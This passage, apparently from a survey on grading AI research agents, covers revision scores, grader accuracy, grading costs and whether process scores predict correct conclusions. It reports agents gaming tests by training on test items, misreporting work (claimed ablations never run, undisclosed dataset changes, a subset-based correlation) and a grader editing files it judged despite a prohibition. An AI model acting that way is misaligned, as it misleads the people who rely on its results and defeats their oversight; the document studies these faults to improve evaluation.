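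The lower figure in each range assumes that no run contains both patterns, and the upper figure assumes as much overlap as possible. The ranges leave out contradictions that the agent answered with a rival hypothesis and any that the labelling model missed, and they count runs rather than single contradictions. Even so, they suggest that agents revised at least one idea in about half or more of the runs where they met contrary evidence, a much better record than 26% implies. The text of the paper's appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but its table gives 41% and 21%. The table is probably right, since its figures average out close to the headline rates.

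The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs and meet at most one contradiction per run:

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a contradiction | 20 | 80 |
| Runs in which the agent revised | 18 | 40 |
| Rate per run | 18% | 40% |
| Rate per opportunity | 90% | 50% |

The rate per opportunity is the better measure of how an agent responds to contrary evidence. But the cautious agent may have met few contradictions because it tested only safe predictions, and its 90% rate would not show this. Graders should publish the number of contradictions per run next to the rate.

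Shi and colleagues measure the share of contradicted ideas that an agent repairs or explains. On PostTrainBench, which tested newer models, those with at least five scored runs averaged between 0.43 and 0.67. But only 32 of the 70 runs had enough contradictions for a score. Updating may also be easier when a task spells out how well each hypothesis fits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) scored belief updating as one of four reasoning steps in such a task, and weaker agents often succeeded at it.

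### Making agents record their predictions and beliefs

Revision is easier to grade if the agent has to write down what it believes. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a registry for its hypotheses. For each one, the agent records a predicted observation and the probability that the hypothesis is true. Each time it attaches a result as evidence, it states a new probability. It can't delete or overwrite entries. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if its probability is at most 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it can't test any further, giving a reason.

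In one example, a single result lowered a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, and the agent marked it as refuted. By Bayes' rule, the change in the odds shows how strong the agent took the evidence to be:

$$\frac{P(\text{result if true})}{P(\text{result if false})} = \frac{0.16/0.84}{0.35/0.65} \approx 0.35$$

The agent therefore treated the result as nearly three times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A grader could do this calculation, which isn't part of the protocol, and ask whether the result was that informative.

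The paper tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation model prefers, and why. On one question, it compared three runs of a GPT-5.5 agent that used the protocol with three runs of one that worked from a plan. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. The protocol agent followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time. Part of this contrast comes from how updates were counted. Any change the protocol agent made to a probability in the registry automatically counted as a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so a language model had to find any updates in its prose.

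Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The paper notes that the agent may have given high probabilities only to ideas that deserved them, or may not have tested those ideas hard enough. The thresholds could also contribute, because falling from 0.7 to 0.2 takes evidence about nine times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, while falling from 0.35 to 0.2 takes evidence only about twice as likely.

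The registry records when the agent changed its mind and which result it cited. But the agent also decides for itself whether a result is trustworthy enough to count, so an independent grader still has to check the result. Weaker models sometimes didn't keep the registry up to date. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

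Zhang and colleagues use an experiment card in their robot-navigation system. Before training starts, an agent writes the expected result on the card, along with the outcome that would falsify it. The agent can't change either entry once the experiment runs. Other agents then add the result, an interpretation and the next open question. The team ran two versions of the system, one of which consulted a model of a researcher's preferences. The two versions falsified 20 and 19 of their own hypotheses, out of 27 each. In one case, a method improved the score by 2.6 points, but the hypothesis was recorded as falsified because the predicted gain was at least 3.

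The share of falsified hypotheses isn't a good score, since an agent can lower it by predicting smaller gains. The cards are more useful for following a revision from one experiment to the next. In one series, the first experiment was meant to make the robot's controller steadier. It did, but only by making the controller less sensitive to obstacles, and the hypothesis failed. A second experiment with a larger network also failed. The analysis then traced the problem to the training examples, in which the expert controller never moved sideways. In the third experiment, the system generated new examples with sideways movement, and the score rose to 91.0, compared with 78.7 for the original method. This is a clear repair because the log contains both failed predictions, the diagnosis and the change that followed from it.

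The cards didn't guarantee that agents would act on what they learned. In the same version of the system, agents on about seven lines of research reached this diagnosis before one of them changed the examples. It's also unclear how much the cards helped, because both versions used them. The team's earlier system tended to refine its best method instead of testing ideas, but the new system differs from it in other ways too.

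In *EvoBelief* (2026), each competing hypothesis has a prediction before a test, so one measurement can support one hypothesis and contradict the others. The paper also has a rule that would help with counting evidence. All the readings from one experimental design count as a single test, so an agent can't make its case look stronger by splitting an experiment into many steps.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

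Without such a protocol, a revision score depends on how much the agent happens to write down. Shi and colleagues measured how often agents stated a conjecture, question or prediction no later than the first experiment that tested it. The averages on PostTrainBench were:

| Model | Ideas stated before or at the first test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% |
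| Claude Fable 5 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% |

None of the 12 runs by Claude Opus 5 had enough visible contradictions for a revision score, and only one of the ten by Claude Fable 5 did. This makes the two models look like extreme experimenters in Dunbar and Klahr's sense, but their logs may leave out the reasoning that came before each experiment. Shi and colleagues give the same explanation for Opus 5's low Experiment score.

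The April study gives some reason to suspect the logs. Its scaffold made agents write out their reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses in response to refutation more than the other two models did. Sonnet 4.5 is an older model and the tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence about Opus 5 and Fable 5.

A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without an instruction to write a one-line prediction before each experiment. If the instruction raised the score but the agent ran much the same experiments, the original score mostly measured what the agent logged. If the experiments changed too, the instruction had altered how the agent worked, and the comparison would be weaker evidence about what the original score measured.

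Until someone runs such a test, graders should treat reasoning absent from the logs as missing data and compare revision scores only between agents whose logs contain similar amounts of reasoning. The code can supply some of the missing information. If a filter fails and the agent's next version exempts rare examples, the change looks like a repair even without a note. But if the agent drops the filter for a good reason and never writes it down, the log looks the same as if it had no reason.

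## How accurate the graders are and what grading costs

A grader can miss faults or report ones that aren't there, even with a complete log. Its accuracy depends partly on how much of the record it is given. Experts can check its work, but their time may cost more than the agent's runs.

### Papers, code and logs

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults in the work of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2:

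- *inappropriate benchmark selection*: choosing test datasets on which it is easy to do well
- *data leakage*: letting the test data influence training
- *metric misuse*: reporting only the measure that makes a method look best
- *post-hoc selection bias*: reporting only the best results, as in Run A

They invented a task in which a model accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Neither system's language model could have seen the task in training, and the team could control its difficulty.

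To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. This happened because the system had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, not because of leakage, and its papers didn't always disclose the change.

To test for selection bias, the team gave each system five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

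The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy datasets when it could see the best known score on each, while Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list. The team found no deliberate misuse of metrics.

They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, look for each fault in 200 cases, half of which contained it. The table compares its results from the paper alone with its results from the paper, logs and code:

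| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, all records | Faults caught, all records | Sound cases wrongly flagged, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The overall F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Detection of leakage improved the most, but the team had to create the leakage cases by hand. They describe changing the code and logs to add the leak, but not the paper, so a grader with only the paper may have had no leak to find.

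The 30% false-alarm rate would matter more in practice than in this test, because most faults will occur in fewer than half of runs. If 10 runs in 100 had a given fault, the classifier would flag about eight of them along with 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Checking for all four faults makes this worse, because a run with none of them has a 77% chance of getting at least one flag if the errors are independent.

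A later study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used stronger agents and complete papers. Three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, and an automated reviewer scored each manuscript from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and pairs of the study's authors inspected the papers and files by hand.

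| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score with code and logs | Reported results or settings don't match the files | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Every agent's score fell when reviewers could see the files, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The last column includes papers that used one seed where the comparison needed several, or a single small dataset. The inspectors also found that 24% of the papers departed from the experimental plan, for instance by leaving out a planned ablation.

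However, the two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so the drop can't be attributed to the files alone. The size of the drop also doesn't closely track the number of papers with a mismatch. Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores fell by almost the same amount, though Kimi Code had more than twice as many such papers.

Separate evidence suggests that the manuscript-only scores mean little. When the same reviewer scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. Given the spread of the scores, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

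*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison. Its evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's plan, report and code, reruns the experiments and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The researchers tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Agents did 20 of the projects and humans did the other 10.

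The full evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the lower figure suggests a systematic error, and the restricted versions did tend to mark too many items as failed. Some of the gap therefore reflects how they handled missing evidence. A grader that could answer "can't tell" might do better.

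Some faults are very hard to find without the code. In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent reran the analysis on the full dataset and got 0.72. An earlier account of the project, *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), describes an agent that claimed to have run ablations, though its code showed that it had not.

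### Comparing graders with experts

Bai and colleagues had one expert assess each project with the same checklist as MechEvalAgent. The two found different problems:

| | Expert found it | Expert missed it |
|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent found it | 67 | 51 |
| MechEvalAgent missed it | 20 | Unknown |

If all 138 issues are real, MechEvalAgent found 86% of them and the experts 63%. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two overlapping counts gives a total of

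$$\frac{118 \times 87}{67} \approx 153$$

so both would have missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that finding an issue one way makes it no likelier to be found the other way, and obvious issues are easy for both.

Some of the 51 extra issues may not be faults, though. Many of the disagreements about reproducibility were over whether repeated blocks of code were redundant, which has little to do with whether a result is true. The team also ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If each run independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the combined verdict would wrongly fail that item 14% of the time.

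Raw agreement of 80% is also less impressive when most items pass, because much of that agreement could occur by chance. If each issue is one failed checklist item, the 71 disagreements imply about 355 items, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only a little over 0.5.

The experts also co-wrote the study, and they made mistakes too. One criticised an agent for switching models without justification, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load. In another project, MechEvalAgent missed that a figure came from a single translation task instead of the average over all tasks, but an expert noticed.

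In *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, wrote rubrics with 8,316 separate requirements for this, and tested several judges on attempts that people had already graded. They call this test JudgeEval:

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
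| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

These models are old, and current judges may well do better. The table still shows that a higher price doesn't guarantee better grading. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and did worse, while o1 cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini and scored only 0.01 higher. The judges graded the submitted code and its output, not the log of how the agent worked, so JudgeEval doesn't measure how well they would recognise an unfair baseline or an abandoned hypothesis.

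A judge with an F1 of 0.83 can also distort the final scores. Suppose it marks 17% of met requirements as unmet and 17% of unmet ones as met. A submission that meets 20% of the requirements would then score about 30%, and one that meets 80% would score about 70%. The two would still rank in the right order, but the gap between their scores would shrink by about a third.

Graders may be more accurate on narrow questions. Gritta and colleagues had judges check whether an agent had taken specific steps, such as using a search tool, and GPT-4.1's answers matched human annotations 94–99% of the time. But the study covered general assistant tasks and used only 133 checklist questions, so the narrow wording may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

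### Comparing graders with an audit

People outside the grading project can provide a more independent check. The auditors of PostTrainBench ruled on 90 of its 91 runs and found that agents had cheated in 11, by putting test items into the training data or using a prohibited model. Shi and colleagues scored the logs of these runs for reward hacking without using the rulings, and flagged 10 of the 11. The log of the eleventh did not contain the script that produced the training data.

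Their figures by target test show that they flagged other runs too:

| Target test | Runs | Flagged | Ruled cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| HealthBench | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| GPQA | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| AIME | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 23 | 11 |

The auditors ruled that 10 of the 23 flagged runs were cheating. The other 13 may include the HumanEval run they didn't rule on, so the method flagged 12 or 13 of the 79 runs they cleared.

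These extra flags may be justified, because the method counts more kinds of breach than the audit does. The method also flags picking the luckiest seed, choosing a final model by its score on part of the test without confirming it on the rest, and reporting a partial score as the full one. An agent could do any of these without training on test items. The false-alarm rate is therefore between zero and about 16%, depending on how many of the extra flags are justified. Someone would have to read the 13 logs to find out.

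The detection rate is uncertain too. Detecting 10 of 11 cases is consistent with a true rate from about 59% to nearly 100%. Eight of the cheating runs were on one target test, BFCL, which measures how well a model calls software functions. A rule that flagged every BFCL run would have caught those eight.

The audit also tests only the reward-hacking score. A grader could be good at spotting stolen test items but poor at judging whether an experiment supports a claim, so the result of 10 out of 11 isn't evidence that the scores for Evidence, Experiment or Revision are accurate.

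### Why stable scores can still be wrong

When Shi and colleagues rescored logs with a different judge, the median change was 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the same judge. The average changes on the four competence axes vary more:

| | Evidence | Experiment | Revision | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same log, same judge | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Same log, different judge | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
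| Same agent, second run | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Different agents | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The Experiment score looks fairly stable, since it varies several times as much between agents as it does when the grader rereads the same log. The Revision score doesn't look stable, because rereading the same log changes it by 0.16, almost two-thirds of the typical difference between agents. A single Revision score is therefore weak evidence of which of two agents is better.

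Changing the judge changed the Evidence score by 0.16, about as much as changing the agent did. The second row comes from a different benchmark, with at most 12 logs per score and only two for Revision, so the comparison is rough. Still, comparing Evidence scores from different judges would be unwise.

A stable score can still be wrong, because rescoring reveals only errors that vary between readings. If a judge gets a question wrong 20% of the time at random, a majority vote over three readings reduces the error rate to about 10%, but it can't correct a consistent misreading. Claude Opus 5's low Experiment score, for instance, would probably stay low on a second reading, because the reasoning would still be missing.

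Planting known faults in a log is a better test of whether a score measures what it should than repeatedly rescoring the original log, which wouldn't reveal that the score misses such faults. A grader could take Run B's log, delete the baseline's tuning and nine of its ten seeds, adjust the report to match, and check whether the score falls. The event-graph scores might not fall, because the untuned baseline and missing repetitions wouldn't necessarily count against the agent.

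Luo and colleagues used planted faults for some of their cases. The main drawback is that planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. For example, someone who plants a fault in the code but forgets to change the matching line in the log leaves an inconsistency that a real run wouldn't have. A grader should therefore also be tested on some faults that agents produced on their own.

Graders that can run code may also change the files they are grading. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes did this to justify a pass, even though its instructions prohibited it. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave their reviewers read-only access from the start, which is a sensible default.

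### What each design costs

Costs fall into two groups. Setting up a task includes writing a rubric or verifier, and its cost is the same however many runs follow. Grading includes expert hours, judge calls and computing time, and its cost grows with every run. If setting up a task costs $F$, each task has $m$ runs, and grading one run costs $g$, the cost per run is

$$\frac{F}{m} + g$$

Starace and colleagues spent several weeks and "many tens of hours" of labour on each paper's rubric, from first reading the paper to final approval by one of its authors. Experts also needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand. The team's o3-mini judge cost about $66 per attempt at March 2025 prices, or about $10 if it graded only whether the code was written correctly.

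The judge is expensive because it rereads much of the material for every requirement. It used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per attempt, where a token is a short piece of text. With a model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, grading an attempt would cost about $300. Starace and colleagues report preliminary results from a version of their judge that cut grading costs by a factor of ten.

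The event graph needs a log converter for each benchmark and a median of 652 judge calls per run. Computed rules need a test that scores every saved version. If none exists, someone has to write one, which may be impossible for an open-ended question.

The following estimate covers 100 runs, with ten attempts at each of ten tasks. It assumes that:

- expert time costs $100 an hour, and an expert takes 12 hours to grade a run, as Starace and colleagues assumed in their own cost comparison
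- a rubric takes 40 hours per task
- a rubric judge costs $66 per run
- each of the 652 calls for an event graph uses 10,000 input and 500 output tokens, at $1 and $5 per million
- a log converter takes 20 hours, and all ten tasks can share it
- a verifier takes 40 hours per task
- each run saves ten versions, and scoring a version takes ten minutes on a processor that costs $2 an hour

| Design | Set-up | Grading | Total |
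|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with a rubric | $40,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Judge with a rubric | $40,000 | $6,600 | $46,600 |
| Event graph | $2,000 | $800 | $2,800 |
| Computed rules, new verifiers | $40,000 | $300 | $40,300 |
| Computed rules, existing verifiers | $0 | $300 | $300 |

The figures for expert time, rubric judging and the number of calls come from published work, but the rest are guesses. The size of a judge call is especially uncertain, because the log of a training run can contain very long outputs. With 50,000 input tokens per call, grading with the event graph would cost $3,400 instead of $800. Using a judge that is five times as expensive would raise that to about $17,000.

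The number of tasks matters even more for rubrics. The judge with a rubric would cost $10,600 in total if all 100 runs were attempts at the same task, but $406,600 if every run had its own task, nearly all of it for writing rubrics. Rubrics therefore suit benchmarks that many agents will attempt. For a research group that wants to check 100 different projects, the event graph or a general checklist is more realistic.

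A shorter checklist also saves expert time. Bai and colleagues' experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, including rerunning the experiments. At that rate, grading 100 runs would cost $22,000 instead of $120,000. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's. But a checklist that covers any project in a field won't include the more than 400 task-specific requirements in an average PaperBench rubric.

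### Comparing grading with the cost of the runs

Once the rubrics exist, grading with the judge adds about 17% to the cost of the runs, while having experts grade them would cost three times as much as the runs themselves. These figures assume $400 per run, which Starace and colleagues estimated as the model charges for a 12-hour attempt by an agent built on o1. At that price, 100 runs cost $40,000.

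Zhang, Wang and colleagues spent about $1,000 producing 117 papers with AI agents, or about $9 each. Grading those papers at $66 each would cost about $7,700, nearly eight times as much as producing them. A more elaborate system called FARS reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper, so the same grading would add about 6% to the cost.

A lab that can afford thousands of cheap runs may therefore be unable to afford to grade them all. In experiments that train large models, computing time can cost thousands of dollars per run, so even the $300 judge adds little to the total.

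Even the cheaper designs are expensive to use in a training loop. Scoring 10,000 runs with an event graph would take about 6.5 million judge calls and cost roughly $80,000 on the assumptions above.

### Sampling and screening

A lab can estimate how often its agents make serious mistakes by grading a random sample of runs. Suppose 30 of its 100 runs have a serious fault. Expert review of 20 random runs would cost $24,000, compared with $120,000 for all 100, and would estimate the share of faulty runs to within about 18 percentage points. Reviewing 50 would cost $60,000 and narrow this to about nine points. But a sample doesn't show whether a particular unreviewed run is faulty, so it is a poor way to decide which findings to trust.

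A cheap grader can screen every run and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. The saving depends on how many sound runs the grader flags by mistake. For the table below, we assume that 20 of the 100 runs are faulty, that the screening grader costs $66 per run and is as accurate as Luo and colleagues' classifier, and that experts catch every fault in the runs they read. The table excludes the cost of writing rubrics.

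| Plan | Runs that experts read | Cost | Faulty runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 100 | $120,000 | 20 |
| Experts read a random 20 | 20 | $24,000 | 4 |
| Judge screens, experts read the flagged runs | 40 | $54,600 | 16 |
| As above, plus ten random unflagged runs | 50 | $66,600 | 16 |

Screening cuts the bill by more than half but misses about four of the 20 faulty runs. Most of the expert time is spent on false alarms, since 24 of the 40 flagged runs are sound. If the screen wrongly flagged 10% of sound runs instead of 30%, experts would read about 24 runs and the bill would fall to about $35,000. Reducing false alarms therefore saves much more than finding a cheaper judge, which could save at most $6,600.

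The real number of faults found would probably be lower, because experts also miss faults. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the experts missed 51 of the problems that MechEvalAgent reported. An expert who sees the judge's reasons along with the log might find more faults, but might also accept false alarms too readily.

Grading the ten unflagged runs adds $12,000 and usually finds at most one more fault. Its purpose is to estimate how much the screen misses. Ten runs is a small sample for this, since it would include none of the four missed runs about half the time. A lab that graded a new batch every month could pool the results of several batches.

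Some screening doesn't need a judge. Starace and colleagues searched their agents' logs for the addresses of banned websites, had people check the matches, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs as a result. A similar program could count the runs behind each side of a comparison and would flag Run A at almost no cost.

A cheap check is useful as a screen only if it catches the faults that matter. PaperBench's code-only version cuts grading costs by about 85%, but o1's scores on the code-only and full versions had a correlation of only 0.48. An agent can write correct code and never run it, or run it and get the wrong result. Labs should measure how many faulty runs a screen misses before using it to decide which logs experts can skip.

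## Whether good process scores go with trustworthy conclusions

Even an accurate and affordable grader would be of little use if careful runs reached false conclusions as often as careless ones. Several studies have compared process scores with results, but they count different things as a good result, and most compare whole agents instead of single runs.

### High scores, correct answers and claims that hold up

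A run can get a high task score, such as 71.5% accuracy on a test set. It can give a correct answer, one that matches an answer key. Or it can produce a claim that replicates, such as an improvement of one method over another that still appears when someone retrains both with new seeds.

A high task score, a sound experiment and a correct conclusion don't always occur together. Run A has a high task score, but its claim would probably fail a replication. An agent that tested the same method properly and found no reliable gain would report a lower score, but its claim would hold up. An agent can also give a correct answer from memory without running the experiment, which may have happened in the RE-Bench scaling-law task.

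Someone who wants to build on a finding mostly needs it to replicate. None of the studies of AI agents in this section measures whether findings replicate. They use task scores, answer keys or expert reviews, which take less work to obtain.

### Comparing agents and comparing runs

Suppose two agents each do 100 runs, half of them careful and half hasty:

| | Process score | Correct conclusions |
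|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, careful runs | 0.8 | 70% |
| Strong agent, hasty runs | 0.6 | 70% |
| Weak agent, careful runs | 0.5 | 40% |
| Weak agent, hasty runs | 0.3 | 40% |

The strong agent has the higher average process score (0.7 against 0.4) and is right more often. But for either agent, a careful run is no more likely to be right than a hasty one. The process score could therefore help someone choose between the agents, but not decide whether to believe one of the strong agent's findings.

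Pooling all 200 runs hides this. The covariance between process scores $p$ and correctness $y$ has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(p, y) = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\bar p_a, \bar y_a)}_{\text{between agents}} + \underbrace{\text{average of Cov}_a(p, y)}_{\text{within agents}}$$

where $\bar p_a$ and $\bar y_a$ are the averages for agent $a$. In the example, the first part is 0.0225 and the second is 0. The pooled correlation is 0.25, all of it from the difference between the agents.

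Within a single agent, higher process scores can even go with less reliable conclusions. An agent may run extra checks because a problem is hard or something has gone wrong, so its most thorough logs could come from its least reliable runs.

Random grading error is another reason to expect weaker correlations within agents. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of this error, but all of it remains in the score of a single run. If half of the variation in single-run scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35.

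### Judged experiment design and useful data

The study by Kuroki and colleagues comes closest to testing whether experiments judged to be good are also informative. Its agents have to work out which of 20 candidate mechanisms explains how a chemical reaction proceeds with a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up. In some mechanisms the catalyst has to be activated first, and in others it gradually stops working or its molecules pair up.

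The benchmark has 200 simulated reactions, ten for each of 20 mechanisms. In each of five rounds, the agent chooses the starting amounts of the raw material, the product and the catalyst. The simulator returns noisy measurements at six time points. A program then fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and shows the agent how well each one fits.

A reaction counts as identified if the true mechanism fits best after the fifth round, whatever the agent itself concludes. The accuracy figure therefore measures whether the agent collected data that single out the right mechanism. This makes it a good test of experiment design, though it is a poor way to tell whether agents draw sound conclusions.

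Kuroki and colleagues compared ten models with two automatic methods for choosing experiments. One method spreads the experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other uses the results so far to pick the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also beat both methods. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the even spread, and Qwen3-32B did worse than both methods.

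Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 1,200 pieces of reasoning, 120 from each model, taken from rounds 2 to 4 on 40 of the reactions. A judge's scores for its own model's reasoning did not count. The judges gave 0, 1 or 2 for each of four steps: updating beliefs after a result, telling the hypotheses apart, designing an experiment that separates them, and predicting what each hypothesis implies for that experiment.

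Nearly every model scored well on updating beliefs, so that score couldn't be used to separate good models from bad ones. Most also scored well on telling hypotheses apart. Scores for design and prediction varied much more, and they rose with accuracy. The figures below are rank correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order.

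| | Experiment design | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.92 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.74 (0.22 to 0.96) |
| Judges' agreement with one expert | 0.82 (0.54 to 0.97) | 0.86 (0.46 to 0.99) |
| Judges' agreement with another expert | 0.58 (−0.12 to 0.88) | 0.92 (0.63 to 1.00) |

The design score is more strongly linked to accuracy, but expert marks support it less. Two researchers with chemistry expertise each marked 60 of the pieces, six per model, without knowing which model wrote them or how the judges had scored them. For one expert, the interval for agreement on design includes zero, so Kuroki and colleagues treat the link between design and accuracy as suggestive.

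One pair of examples shows what the judges rewarded. Both agents had narrowed the same reaction down to a few possible mechanisms. In some, the catalyst needs activating, and in another, it needs an extra molecule of raw material. The higher-scoring agent proposed running the reaction with very little raw material. It predicted that the reaction would stall if the catalyst needed the extra molecule and continue if it needed activating. The other agent proposed adding product to see whether activation could be reversed, although product isn't directly involved in activation. It also didn't say clearly what result it expected under each mechanism.

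A correlation across ten models can't show that good design scores cause good experiments, because a more capable model may both write clearer explanations and choose better conditions. The judges scored the reasoning without seeing how informative the experiment turned out to be, so a plausible explanation for a useless experiment could earn full marks.

Kuroki and colleagues also tested the effect of explicitly instructing nine of the models to carry out the four steps, comparing 1,078 matched pairs of responses with and without the instructions. Average prediction scores rose for all nine models. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every model's 95% interval included zero. These intervals don't rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the higher prediction scores are not evidence of one.

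The test is less informative about design because the instructions produced only small and mixed changes in design scores, so there was little reason to expect better data. With the instructions in place, models with higher design scores still had higher accuracy (0.97), while the link between prediction scores and accuracy became weaker and uncertain (0.59, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.93). A grader choosing between these criteria should probably pick design, since it is closer to what the agent does.

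When a benchmark has a known list of hypotheses, a grader can also measure more directly how much an experiment reduces uncertainty. If 20 mechanisms are equally plausible before the experiment and two are equally plausible afterwards, the uncertainty has fallen from 4.3 bits to 1 bit. Kuroki and colleagues track a similar measure for each agent. In real research nobody has the full list of hypotheses, so a grader usually has to judge the design by reading it.

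### Coding agents and report-writing agents

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) compared four scaffolds for coding agents on 100 software tasks, with about 410 runs in all. All four used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so differences between models can't explain the results. The process score is a weighted sum of seven parts, including planning, testing, recovering from errors and keeping the code working between steps. The outcome score depends on whether the finished code passes its tests and has the features the task asked for.

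| Scaffold | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Agent-Rigor has the highest process and outcome scores. The other three scaffolds show no clear pattern, since Agent-Skills has the lowest process score but the second-highest outcome score. The apparent relationship between process and outcome therefore depends on Agent-Rigor alone.

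Madiraju and Madiraju developed the Agent-Rigor scaffold and disclose this as a conflict of interest. Agent-Rigor makes agents write a plan before they write code, and the benchmark gives marks for having one. Planning accounts for about two-thirds of Agent-Rigor's lead over the average of the other three scaffolds. They acknowledge that its high process score is partly built into the benchmark. Its higher outcome score isn't built in that way, but it could come from any of the differences between Agent-Rigor and the other scaffolds.

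Within each scaffold, the correlation between process and outcome was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline, and neither was statistically significant. Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that discipline mainly prevents disastrous failures across the whole system, while task difficulty determines most individual results. The data are also consistent with discipline making no difference to individual results.

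But these correlations don't rule out a useful relationship. With about 100 runs, a measured correlation of 0.12 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.31. Much of the process score also doesn't reflect what the agent did. For example, only 20 tasks test whether an agent knows when to stop, and every run on the other 80 gets a neutral 0.5 for that part.

AI-written research reports show a similar pattern. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the MiroMind team, tested 13 commercial and in-house systems that search the web and write long reports. A judge scored each system's log on criteria including how broadly it searched, how it responded to conflicting evidence and how well the final report matched what the system had found. Other models scored each report's quality and checked its factual claims.

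The MiroMind team describes process quality as broadly predictive of the outcome, but its overall outcome score includes the process score. A fairer test is to compare the process score with the share of correct factual claims. In the published figures for the 70 text-only tasks, the rank correlation between the two is 0.80. This depends heavily on four systems, one from OpenAI and three from MiroMind, which take the top four places on both measures. Among the other nine, the correlation is 0.42, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems.

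The team's figures also show that report quality is a poor guide to whether a report's claims are correct. Kimi-K2.5's reports had the second-highest quality score of the 13 systems but the third-lowest share of correct claims.

### New ideas late in a run

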